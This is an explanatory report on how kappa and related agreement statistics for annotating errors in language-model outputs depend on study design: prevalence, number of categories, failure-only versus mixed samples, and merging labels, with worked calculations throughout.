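# Why agreement between raters on errors in language-model outputs depends on how the study is designed

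## What a reliability figure for error annotation measures

Error annotation means marking what is wrong with the outputs of a large language model (LLM). The raters can be people or other models, and they usually work from a written list of error types. Researchers use the labels to make claims such as "a third of this model's failures are arithmetic slips", which mean little if a second rater would have labeled the same outputs differently. So they ask two or more raters to label some of the outputs separately, and publish a figure for how well the raters agree. The usual figure is kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

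Published kappas for error annotation differ widely. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, reported 0.88 for a list of 14 ways in which teams of LLMs go wrong. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, had two people look for 17 kinds of error in 42 failed runs by LLM agents (models that work through a task in steps, often with tools) and got 0.472. The raters in the two studies were doing different jobs, and equally skilled raters can get a kappa near either figure depending on the job. The gap therefore doesn't show that Cemri and colleagues had clearer definitions or more careful raters, though they may have.

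### Agreeing and being right

In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that if different people consistently produce similar labels, they have probably understood the guidelines in the same way and will keep applying them consistently. Agreement is therefore evidence that the labels are reliable. Labels are valid if they capture what is really there. Unreliable labels are unlikely to be valid, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. But reliable labels can still be invalid, because two raters can share a mistake.

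Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked native speakers whether models had correctly answered problems from an eleven-language maths benchmark, and compared their verdicts with those of an LLM that had inspected the same transcripts. In one pair of problems, the English text gives a man's dogs "13 puppies with spots" each, but the Bengali translation left out the spots. The reference answer, 89%, depends on that detail. The Bengali text supports 11%, which is what the Bengali transcripts generally gave. The Bengali reviewer judged all 31 transcripts wrong, and the LLM inspector had scored all twelve models at zero on these problems. The reviewer and the LLM agreed almost perfectly, even though most of the models had correctly solved the problem they were given.

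*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data, points out that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than careless annotation.

### Kappa, worked through once

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, overstates their reliability when one label dominates. If 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another, two raters who assign labels at random at those rates will still agree on 90.5% of the items. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect. They found that a judge could agree with humans on more than 90% of answers and still give the model being tested a score over ten points away from the human one.

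Kappa deals with this by asking how much of the agreement that chance left open the raters actually achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the raters labelled independently, each at their own overall rates. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced this version in 1960 with an example in which each parent in 200 couples chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Warrens (2010) reprints the table of their choices in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, with each cell given as a share of the 200 couples.

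| | Mother: type 1 | Mother: type 2 | Mother: type 3 | Father's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father: type 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Father: type 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Father: type 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Mother's total | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The couples who agree sit on the diagonal, so observed agreement is 0.44 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.70.

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each group chose each type. Fathers chose type 1 half the time and mothers 60% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, both parents would pick type 1 in 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of couples. The same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 for type 2 and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for type 3, for a total chance agreement of 0.41.

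Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.29 / 0.59, or 0.49. Chance predicts that 82 couples would agree, and 140 did, which is 58 of the 118 further agreements that were possible. The calculation does not use the child's true type, which nobody knows here.

Fleiss' kappa, a common relative of Cohen's kappa, handles any number of raters. It calculates the share of rater pairs who agree on each item (one in three if only two of three raters match) and averages this over the items. It then estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. Artstein and Poesio note that it therefore extends an older measure, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, which uses a separate set of label rates for each rater. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how LLM agents coordinate, used Fleiss' kappa for four expert annotators, who reached 0.398 on one of the qualities they judged.

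Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated with missing labels, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. For unordered categories, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. On the parents' table, Cohen's kappa is 0.492, Fleiss' kappa is 0.487 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.488. The choice between them matters little there, but it matters more when raters use the categories at very different rates.

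The amount of agreement expected by chance can greatly affect Cohen's kappa. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), two annotators sorted 61 failed attempts by LLMs to write code with unfamiliar programming interfaces into six categories. They agreed on 90.2% of them, for a kappa of 0.88. The two annotators in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but their kappa was 0.472. These figures imply chance agreement of about 20% for the six categories and 75% for the 17 error codes, which annotators usually marked as absent. Kappa compares disagreement with the percentage left after subtracting chance agreement. Disagreement on about 10% of items is an eighth of the 80% left in *NovelAPIBench*, while disagreement on 13% of decisions is more than half of the 25% left in Zhou and colleagues' study.

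Nearly all of the gap between those two kappas comes from the chance term, which depends on how many categories there are and how often each one occurs. The correction is still worth keeping, because without it a rater who says "no" to everything would score well in Zhou and colleagues' setting.

### Detection, location and classification

"The raters agreed on the errors" can mean several things. Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building opened." This is wrong because the Chrysler Building opened in 1930 and took the record, and the Empire State Building opened in 1931.

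One rater underlines "Empire State Building" and writes "wrong building". The other, who happens to remember when the Empire State Building opened, underlines "1930" and writes "wrong date". Whether they agree depends on the question:

- Detection is deciding whether the output contains an error at all. They agree.
- Location is deciding which word, sentence or step the error lies in. They disagree about the word. Had the study asked only for the faulty sentence, they would have agreed.
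- Classification is deciding which type of error it is, once an error is taken as given. They disagree, unless the list of types offers nothing finer than "factual error".

A third rater who knew neither date might accept the sentence as correct. That rater would disagree with the others about detection and would never reach the other two questions.

Agreement on where errors occur often needs a separate measure, because raters who underline text are not choosing from a fixed set of categories. This report therefore uses kappa mostly for detection and classification. For location, a common method, according to James, treats one rater's underlined passages as predictions and the other's as the reference, and scores the overlap. If only exact matches count, the two raters of the Eiffel Tower sentence score zero.

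Some studies ask raters a series of questions in a set order. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), annotators first decided whether a piece of evidence described a genuine failure, and only then coded its source, its type and the stage of the work where it arose. Initial agreement was modest, with kappa around 0.3 to 0.4. The paper attributes this largely to ambiguous borderline cases and to inconsistent interpretations of the finer failure types and workflow stages. A reader who saw only the kappa might well have concluded that the annotators could not tell failures from successes.

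### What the raters get and how they answer

Which of these questions a study's kappa covers depends on two features of the study. One is the sample. A failure-only sample contains only wrong outputs, which researchers either selected because they had failed or made wrong by inserting an error. A mixed sample may also contain outputs with no error. Beesetty used both. Native speakers first judged whether each of 179 transcripts was correct. For the 142 they judged wrong, they then said whether the model had identified a key detail of the problem and later dropped or misused it.

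The other feature is the response format. Under forced choice, the rater must pick exactly one option from a list. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) combined forced choice with a failure-only sample. Two raters assigned one of seven causes to each of 30 cases in which LLM judges had given the wrong verdict on an agent's work. They agreed on 29, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.957, and the remaining case plausibly fitted two causes. The raters did not have to detect errors, because they already knew that something had gone wrong in every case.

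A forced-choice study can also use a mixed sample, with some outputs that contain errors and some that don't, provided the list has a "no error" option. Each answer then records both whether the rater found an error and what type it was, so a single kappa cannot show whether low agreement comes from detection or classification.

Multi-label annotation lets the rater mark several error types, or none. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each annotator answered yes or no for each of 17 codes on each of 42 runs, and one pooled kappa covers all 714 decisions. Every run had failed, so this was not a mixed sample, even though most of the answers were "no". Still, the format involves something much like detection, because an annotator who knows that a run failed has to decide whether each of the 17 faults is present, and can overlook any of them.

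### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually taken from the scale in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On this scale, values below 0 are poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Agreement was therefore almost perfect among Cemri and colleagues' raters and moderate among Zhou and colleagues', which can read as a judgment of the raters themselves.

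Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The two neurologists gave the same grade to 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients. Cohen's kappa for that table is 0.208, which falls between "slight", which ends at 0.20, and "fair", which starts at 0.21.

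Scales for interpreting kappa differ. One quoted in *KappaAcc* (Bakeman, 2022) calls 0.40 to 0.60 fair, 0.60 to 0.75 good and anything higher excellent, so a kappa of 0.472 is fair on that scale but moderate on another. Bakeman's more serious complaint is that such cutoffs don't adjust for the circumstances that affect kappa, above all the number of categories. Bakeman argues that no single value is acceptable everywhere and that researchers would do better to ask whether their raters are accurate enough. That seems right for error annotation, because the cutoffs stay the same whether the sample is failure-only or mixed, and whether raters make one choice among seven categories or 17 separate decisions.

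### The claim to test

Raters plausibly agree less, in general, when the sample can include outputs without errors. If raters know that an output contains an error, they only have to say what it is. Otherwise, they must first find any error, and one rater may miss an error that another sees.

Raters should agree less on a sample that mixes correct and wrong outputs than on a failure-only sample when noticing the error is the hard part, as with a wrong date in a fluent sentence, because the mixed sample adds a difficult decision. They should agree more on the mixed sample when noticing the error is easy and naming its type is hard. Checking a number against a reference answer is easy, and Beesetty's native speakers and the LLM inspector reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 when they did this on a mixed sample. Two native speakers reached only 0.66 when they separately judged whether the wrong answers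 showed the noticed-and-dropped pattern, although they worked from the same definition and example.

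## What the arithmetic predicts for raters of fixed skill

We can calculate how much a kappa depends on the task by keeping the raters' skill constant and changing the task. Gardner published a model for this in 1995, and Bakeman built the KappaAcc program around it. In the model, every output has one true label, and each rater's accuracy is a fixed probability of giving that label.

Bakeman uses a simple version in which both raters are equally accurate, whatever the true label. When they are wrong, they are equally likely to pick any of the wrong labels. They also make their mistakes independently, so the second rater is no more likely to mislabel an output that the first mislabeled than any other output with the same true label. Real raters don't quite fit these assumptions, and some of the departures matter a lot.

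### More categories, same skill

Call the raters' accuracy a and the number of categories K. The raters agree if both are right, which has probability a². They also agree if both pick the same wrong label. Each rater picks any particular wrong label with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), so both pick it with the square of that probability, and there are K − 1 wrong labels to coincide on. Adding these up gives:

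observed agreement = a² + (1 − a)² / (K − 1)

If the categories are equally common, each rater uses each label 1/K of the time. Chance agreement is then K × (1/K)², or 1/K.

For raters who are 90% accurate and have two categories, observed agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is 0.32/0.5, or 0.64. Longer lists give the same raters higher kappas:

| Categories | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
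|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.200 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.811 | 0.071 | 0.80 |

The raters agree slightly less often with 14 categories than with two, but their kappa is much higher because chance agreement has almost disappeared. Most of the rise comes from the first few categories added. Kappa cannot exceed 0.81 here, however many categories there are, because the two raters are both right at once only 81% of the time.

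With equally common categories, the calculation simplifies to:

kappa = [(Ka − 1) / (K − 1)]²

The part in square brackets is one rater's accuracy, corrected for guessing. It is 0 for a rater who guesses at random and 1 for a rater who is always right. Kappa is the square of this figure because both raters have to know the answer. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so accurate raters can have a modest kappa. For example, a rater who is 90% accurate on a two-way choice has a corrected accuracy of 0.8, and two such raters have a kappa of 0.64.

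Categories are seldom equally common. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* uses a similar model to show that observed agreement depends only on accuracy and the number of categories, while chance agreement and kappa also depend on how common each category is. The categories' shares affect kappa only through their variance, which measures how unequal they are, so swapping the shares of arithmetic errors and misreadings would not change kappa.

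For 90% accurate raters with 14 categories, mildly uneven category frequencies barely lower kappa. If three types make up half of the errors and the other 11 share the rest equally, kappa is 0.79 instead of 0.80. If a single category covers 80% of the outputs, kappa drops to 0.60. *Detecting Sequential Patterns and Determining Their Reliability with Fallible Observers* (Bakeman, 1997) reported that equally accurate observers get lower kappas with a few categories of uneven frequency than with many of similar frequency. Bakeman's later rule of thumb is that with more than five categories, neither their number nor their unevenness matters much. That seems right for most lists of error types, but not for a list with one dominant label, and "no error" could easily be that label.

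Few annotation studies are large enough to detect the predicted difference between five categories and 14. *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, by He, Baker and colleagues, reports a simulation that drew repeated samples from two-label data with a known kappa. When the true kappa was 0.6, about 14% of 60-item samples gave a kappa above 0.7, compared with 3% of 200-item samples. A gap of 0.03 between two studies of 60 outputs could easily be noise.

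### Detection when errors are rare

Detection has only two labels, and raters may be better at one than the other. It therefore needs two measures of skill. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong outputs that a rater flags as wrong. Specificity, Sp, is the share of correct outputs that a rater passes. If a proportion π of the outputs contain an error, each rater's overall flag rate is:

q = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

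The first term covers errors the rater catches, and the second covers false alarms. Both raters flag the same output with probability πSe² + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)². If their flags were unrelated, this probability would be q².

Since both raters flag at the same rate, every shared flag beyond chance comes with one shared pass beyond chance. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance agreement by twice the excess in shared flags, and the most it could exceed chance is 2q(1 − q). The twos cancel. Subtracting q² from the probability of a shared flag leaves π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)², so:

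kappa = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

The term (Se + Sp − 1) reflects the raters' skill and is zero for a rater who flags correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. The term π(1 − π) depends only on the sample. It is largest when half of the outputs are wrong and shrinks to zero as the sample approaches all wrong or all correct.

With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, 1,000 outputs would on average give these results:

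| Outputs with an error | Flags from each rater | Flags in common | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 410 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 180 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 108 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The raters have the same skill in every row and agree on the same number of outputs. In the last row, each rater correctly flags nine outputs and wrongly flags 99. Their false alarms are mostly on different outputs, so only a sixth of each rater's flags match the other's. Kappa falls in the same way when most outputs are wrong, to 0.39 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%.

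This symmetry depends on the raters being as accurate on outputs with errors as on correct ones. People checking fluent text probably overlook errors more often than they invent them. If two raters each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag only 1% of correct outputs, their kappa is 0.41 when half of the outputs contain an error and 0.49 when a tenth do. It peaks at 0.50, when about 17% do. Raters with the opposite fault, who catch 99% of errors but wrongly flag 40% of correct outputs, have a kappa of 0.13 when a tenth of the outputs contain an error. So a more balanced sample can raise or lower kappa, depending on which mistakes the raters make.

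The shape of the curve also depends on the model of how raters behave. *The meaning of kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) uses a different model, in which kappa changes linearly with prevalence instead of rising and then falling.

If every output contains an error, π is 1 and the numerator is zero. Two raters who each notice 90% of the errors agree on 82% of outputs, and chance agreement is also 82%. Two raters who each notice 99% of the errors agree on 98% of outputs, and chance agreement is also 98%. Both pairs have a kappa of 0, although the first misses ten times as many errors as the second. Kappa is undefined for perfect raters, because they flag every output, which makes chance agreement 1 and the formula zero divided by zero.

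In practice, kappa on such a sample could be above zero, because some errors are easier to notice than others. If raters notice half of the errors 99% of the time and the other half 61% of the time, their kappa is 0.23. If they noticed each error 80% of the time, which is the same average, kappa would be 0, so the 0.23 reflects how much the errors vary in difficulty. Researchers therefore can't use detection kappa on a failure-only sample to judge whether raters can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. To measure detection, they need some correct outputs in the sample.

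### Picking one step out of many

When an agent fails after a long run, researchers may ask raters which step went wrong first. This is a location task, but raters choose one step from a list, so kappa applies, though imperfectly.

With 50 steps that raters choose equally often, chance agreement is 2%. Raters who pick the same step in 60% of runs get a kappa of (0.60 − 0.02)/0.98, or 0.59. With ten steps, the same 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56. Kappa is close to raw agreement in both cases because chance agreement is low.

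Raters agree by chance more often when they favour the same answer. If both choose the last step half of the time, chance agreement is at least 25%, and 60% raw agreement gives a kappa of at most 0.47. Differences in run length can complicate the calculation further, since step 7 may be the end of one run and near the start of another.

Ordinary kappa also counts a disagreement between steps 7 and 8 as heavily as one between steps 7 and 40. Weighted kappa can give less weight to small disagreements. One scheme Bakeman describes counts answers one point apart as agreement, which would suit raters who disagree about exactly where a mistake begins. If raters choose each of 50 steps equally often, this raises chance agreement only from 2% to about 6%.

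In Gardner's model, 60% agreement on a long list implies that raters are about 77% accurate, since 0.77² is roughly 0.6. I would be wary of that inference for steps, because the model assumes that each rater's mistakes are spread evenly over all 49 wrong steps. Raters who miss the original slip are more likely to choose the later step where its effects become obvious, so two raters can agree quite often while both are wrong.

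### From kappa back to accuracy

Bakeman recommends that researchers publish an estimate of their raters' accuracy alongside kappa. To produce this estimate, KappaAcc takes the number of categories and their average shares from the raters' agreement table, then uses the model to find how accurate two simulated raters would have to be to get the same kappa.

In Bakeman's example, two observers made 120 judgments with five codes. They agreed on 69% of them, giving a kappa of 0.61, which implies that each observer was 82% accurate. The codes were almost equally common, so the simplified formula gives nearly the same answer. It assumes that each observer knows the answer for some items and guesses the rest. The share they know is the square root of kappa, which is 0.78 here. With five codes, one guess in five is right, so accuracy is 0.78 + 0.22/5, or about 0.82. This is a little below the 85%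 or 90% that Bakeman suggests as reasonable goals.

The same kappa implies quite different accuracy on other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy implied by a kappa of 0.61 |
|---|---|
| Two categories, one covering 90% of items | 95% |
| Two equally common categories | 89% |
| Five equally common categories | 82% |
| 14 equally common categories | 80% |

To reach an agreement score of 0.61, a detection study with rare errors would need much better raters than a study that sorts known failures into 14 types, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.6 is stricter for detection.

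Estimated rater accuracy can also be similar in studies with very different kappas. In *NovelAPIBench*, a kappa of 0.88 for six categories implies raters who are about 95% accurate. Zhou and colleagues' kappa was only 0.472, but if we treat all 17 codes as equally common, that kappa and their raw agreement are consistent with annotators who are 93% accurate both when a fault is present and when it is absent.

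The agreement and kappa from Zhou and colleagues could also come from annotators who found only 58% of the faults that were present and wrongly reported 1% of those that were absent, if faults were present in 24% of decisions instead of 9%. Two summary figures are not enough to determine sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Bakeman avoids the problem by assuming one accuracy for every code, and says that separate accuracies would be hard to justify. A single accuracy is hard to accept for error annotation, where overlooking a fault and inventing one are such different mistakes.

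Shared mistakes cause a different problem. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* warns that two raters' errors may not be independent. Imagine 14 error types that come in seven confusable pairs, such as "misread the question" and "ignored a condition". Raters who are 60% accurate, and always choose the other member of the pair when they are wrong, would get a kappa of 0.48. Using the model to work backwards from that kappa would give an accuracy of 72%.

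Bakeman's inference that real raters must be at least as accurate as the simulated ones doesn't hold if the real raters tend to make the same mistakes. In the Bengali maths transcripts, for example, the human reviewer and the LLM inspector agreed almost perfectly while both followed a reference answer that didn't fit the translated problem. Estimated accuracy is easier to understand than kappa, but unless the true labels of some outputs are known, it is still an estimate of how well the raters agree.

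### Accuracy rarely stays fixed as the list grows

The argument for longer lists assumes that raters stay 90% accurate as categories are added, and this is its most doubtful step. Someone who can easily tell a factual error from a reasoning error may struggle to tell whether a reasoning error came from a false assumption or a skipped step. Each extra category adds a definition to remember and usually another distinction to draw between similar categories.

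In the model, adding categories raises kappa if accuracy stays the same, but a loss of accuracy can cancel the gain. When the number of equally common categories rises from two to 14, kappa stays at 0.64 if accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. When the number rises from five to 14, a fall from 90% to 88% is enough to cancel the gain. If accuracy falls to 75%, kappa with 14 categories is 0.53, lower than the 0.64 the same raters reached with two categories at 90% accuracy.

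So the prediction that longer lists raise kappa is reasonably robust when the comparison is with a yes-or-no question. When the comparison is between a short taxonomy and a long one, I doubt the prediction would withstand much extra confusion from overlapping definitions.

There is little direct evidence on how accuracy changes with the length of a taxonomy. Annotators in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* had trouble with the finer failure types, which is consistent with detail making the task harder. The closest experiment, in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, covered 384 rating sessions of 100 items each and varied the number of categories, how unevenly items were distributed among them, and how difficult the items were. Difficulty accounted for about 59% of the variance in observed chance agreement, and the number of categories accounted for about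 2%.

This suggests that the number of categories matters less than how hard the decisions are. But the experiment treated difficulty as a separate variable. In an error taxonomy, the two may well rise together, because people usually add categories by splitting existing ones.

### High agreement, low kappa

Because kappa depends on prevalence, it can give results that many researchers find absurd. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces two such paradoxes to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described them in 1990. In the better-known one, raters agree on most items, but kappa is very low because one label is much more common than the other. In an example from *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, raters agree on 38 of 46 cases, and kappa is 0.63 when 37% of ratings are positive but lower when 80% are.

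*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports an extreme case with LLM judges. It used difficult prompts to make a small model fail, then had three larger models mark each response "fail" or "pass". Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of responses, but their kappas ranged from −0.11 to −0.05. Almost every response had failed, and each judge marked 90% to 97% of the responses "fail". These percentages fit a set of 30 responses, not the 45 the paper states. If there were 30, the judges passed one, three and three responses, and no two judges passed the same one.

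Kappa is also very unstable with so few passes. If the two judges with three passes each had had one pass in common, their kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11. Khandelwal sensibly recommends treating a near-zero kappa in this setting as a sign of lopsided prevalence, not as proof that the judges' verdicts are unrelated, but the 80% agreement still isn't reassuring.

The other paradox is that kappa can be higher for two raters who disagree about how common errors are than for two who agree. Suppose two raters give the same label to 70 of 100 outputs. If both flag 80 outputs, chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa is 0.06. If one flags 80 and the other flags 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40.

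For the raters who flag 80 and 50 outputs to agree on 70, the one who flags 80 must also flag all 50 that the other flags, so the two differ only in how strict they are. Their kappa of 0.40 is the highest possible with those flag rates. The raters who both flag 80 are equally strict, but each flags 15 outputs that the other passes.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that researchers have exaggerated kappa's problems, and that any reasonable measure must depend on prevalence as well as on the rate of agreement. Prevalence here is how often the raters give a positive label. If two raters each use the same label for 90% of items, they can disagree on at most 20%, so they must agree on at least 80%. At that minimum, their kappa is −0.11. Two of Khandelwal's judges were in this position. They each failed 90% of responses and agreed on 80%, which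 looks high but is the lowest agreement possible at those failure rates.

Some critics reject this defence. Gwet (2013), who devised the rival coefficient in Vach and Gerke's title, complained that earlier defenders of kappa had merely made excuses for it by blaming the distribution of subjects. The experiment on interrater reliability gives the critics some support. Unevenness accounted for 43% of the variance in Cohen's estimate of chance agreement, but almost none of the variance in the observed chance agreement. On average, kappa differed from the observed reliability by 0.32, and raw agreement differed from it by 0.13.

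That result is a strong objection to kappa if "chance agreement" means agreement through lucky guesses. Raters who are sure of every answer may still mostly answer "no", and it would be odd to call all of those matches luck. Vach and Gerke defend a different idea, in which chance agreement is a benchmark for how often the raters would match if their labels were unrelated to each other, and this doesn't require that anyone guesses.

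Their defence is most convincing when judged by how useful the labels are. Suppose that 1% of one model's outputs and 2% of another's contain an error. A rater with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 10.8% of the first model's outputs and 11.6% of the second's, so the twofold difference in error rates would almost disappear. Only one in 12 of the first model's flagged outputs would contain an error. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* makes the related argument that kappa can, under certain conditions, indicate how much mislabelling weakens a measured association.

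A kappa of 0.07 is a good reason to distrust labels like these, but it doesn't mean the raters lack skill. With the same skill, they would score 0.64 if half of the outputs were wrong. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings, which makes it easier to see where the labels are unreliable. At 1% prevalence, when one rater flags an output, the other also flags it 17% of the time, while the corresponding figure for passes is 90%, so nearly all of the weakness is in the flags.

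## How adding, merging and pooling labels changes kappa

When a list of error types includes "no error", a single kappa combines agreement on whether an error exists (detection) with agreement on its type (classification). Counting disagreements instead of agreements makes it easier to see how much each contributes.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, rearrange the usual formula:

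kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Chance disagreement is one minus chance agreement. In one example, two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They disagree on 15% of recordings, and chance predicts they would disagree on 48%. They therefore disagree 0.31 times as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

### Splitting kappa into detection and type

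When two raters label each output "no error" or one of several error types, they can disagree in two ways. Either one rater flags an error and the other doesn't, or both flag an error but name different types. They can't disagree in both ways on the same output, so the total disagreement is the sum of the two kinds. The disagreement expected by chance can be added up in the same way.

Each kind of disagreement then gets its own version of the formula. For detection, this is the ordinary kappa for the yes-or-no question. For types, it is one minus the observed rate of type disagreement divided by the chance rate. Kappa for the whole list is a weighted average of the two:

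kappa = (D × detection kappa + T × type term) / (D + T)

Here D and T are the rates of detection disagreement and type disagreement expected by chance. If each rater flags a share q of the outputs and uses K types equally often, D is 2q(1 − q) and T is q²(1 − 1/K).

With five types, detection has 90% of the weight when the raters flag 22% of outputs, and 71% when they flag half. The two weights are equal only when the raters flag about 71% of outputs. Kappa for the whole list therefore mainly measures detection unless the raters flag most of the sample.

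### Adding correct outputs can lower kappa or raise it

The two cases below use the fixed-accuracy model with five equally common error types. A rater who wrongly flags a correct output picks an error type at random.

In Case A, the raters are poor at detecting errors but good at classifying the ones they catch. Of the outputs, 20% are wrong. Each rater catches 70% of the errors, accepts 90% of the correct outputs, and names the right type for 90% of the errors caught.

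In Case B, half of the outputs are wrong. Each rater has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 but names the right type only 60% of the time.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection disagreements: observed | 228 | 20 |
| Detection disagreements: by chance | 343 | 500 |
| Detection kappa | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Type disagreements: observed | 25 | 294 |
| Type disagreements: by chance | 39 | 200 |
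| Type term | 0.36 | −0.47 |
| Kappa for the whole list | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Kappa for typing a failure-only sample | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The last row gives the kappa the same raters would get if every output were wrong and they only had to name the type of error. Adding correct outputs lowers kappa from 0.77 to 0.34 in Case A and raises it from 0.25 to 0.55 in Case B. Although the raters' skill hasn't changed, Case B has a lower kappa than Case A on the failure-only sample and a higher one on the mixed sample.

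What decides the direction is how detection kappa compares with typing kappa. Suppose that the raters flag equally often, use the types at the same rates, and seldom both flag a correct output. Two raters who each flag a share q will then both flag q² + q(1 − q) × detection kappa of the outputs. Putting that into the formula for the whole list, q cancels, and adding correct outputs raises kappa if:

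detection kappa > typing kappa / (1 − d/2)

Here d is the share of jointly flagged outputs that the raters assign to different error types. To meet the condition, detection kappa would have to be above about 0.84 in Case A, where it is 0.34, and above 0.36 in Case B, where it is 0.96. Detection has to be somewhat more reliable than typing. The share of correct outputs doesn't appear in the condition, but it matters indirectly because it affects detection kappa.

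The rise can be large even when the type labels are worthless. If two raters detect errors perfectly and then choose among five types at random, their kappa for typing is 0, but their kappa for the whole list is 0.43 if half of the outputs are wrong and 0.57 if a tenth are. Both values count as moderate agreement on many scales, and a reader would take that to be agreement about the types of error.

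Case B is plausible. In Beesetty's study, native speakers and an LLM inspector agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct, but their kappa on the failure category was only 0.093.

### What the type term leaves out

The natural measure of how well the raters name types is kappa on the outputs that both raters flagged, which is 0.71 in Case A and 0.25 in Case B. The type term doesn't measure this. It is 0.36 in Case A and −0.47 in Case B.

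They differ because the chance calculation for the whole list also treats the raters' flags as unrelated. In Case B, raters who each flagged half of the outputs at random would both flag 250 in 1,000 and would name different types for 200 of them. The actual raters are good at detection and both flag 490, so they have almost twice as many chances to disagree about the type, and they disagree on 294. A negative type term can therefore mean that the raters found the same errors, not that they named types worse than at random.

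*Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) makes a similar split for observers who mark relevant stretches of a text and then code them. In its worked example, agreement is 0.337 on which stretches are relevant, 0.459 on the codes, and 0.343 overall. As in Case A, the overall figure is very close to the detection figure. The 0.459 covers only text that both observers marked and uses chance rates calculated for that text alone. It corresponds to kappa on jointly flagged outputs, so it can't simply replace the type term in the weighted average.

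In *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ*, Mathet designs a coefficient that measures agreement on categories and ignores missed and extra marks. If one annotator marks 100 passages and another marks only 50 of them, but they give those 50 the same categories, Mathet wants the coefficient to show full agreement. That is right for measuring classification, but the coefficient published alone would hide that one annotator marked half as many passages as the other.

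Another option is to treat "error" as a parent category and the types as its children. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) generalises Fleiss' kappa in this way, comparing raters on a child category only where both chose its parent. This removes the penalty for detecting the same errors, but the result still combines detecting errors and classifying them in one number. With equal weights for all categories, the formula gives 0.52 for both Case A and Case B.

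### Merging two categories

Researchers often merge two error types when they find that raters confuse them. Merging turns some disagreements into agreements and never the reverse, so raw agreement cannot fall. But chance agreement also rises, so kappa can rise or fall.

The three types in Cohen's table of parents' choices, where kappa was 0.49, allow three possible mergers.

| Types merged | Couples who confused them | Number predicted by chance | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
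|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 24 | 66 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 20 | 34 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 | 18 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Merging types 1 and 2 removes the most disagreements, but it is the only merger that lowers kappa. Both types are common, so many couples would be expected to mix them up by chance, and the 24 who did are well below that number. Types 2 and 3 account for the fewest disagreements, but the parents told them apart barely better than chance.

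Warrens gives a test, adapted from Schouten (1986), for whether merging two labels will raise or lower kappa. Across the whole table, 60 couples disagreed, compared with 118 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.51. Merging two labels raises kappa if the ratio for that pair is above 0.51 and lowers it if the ratio is below.

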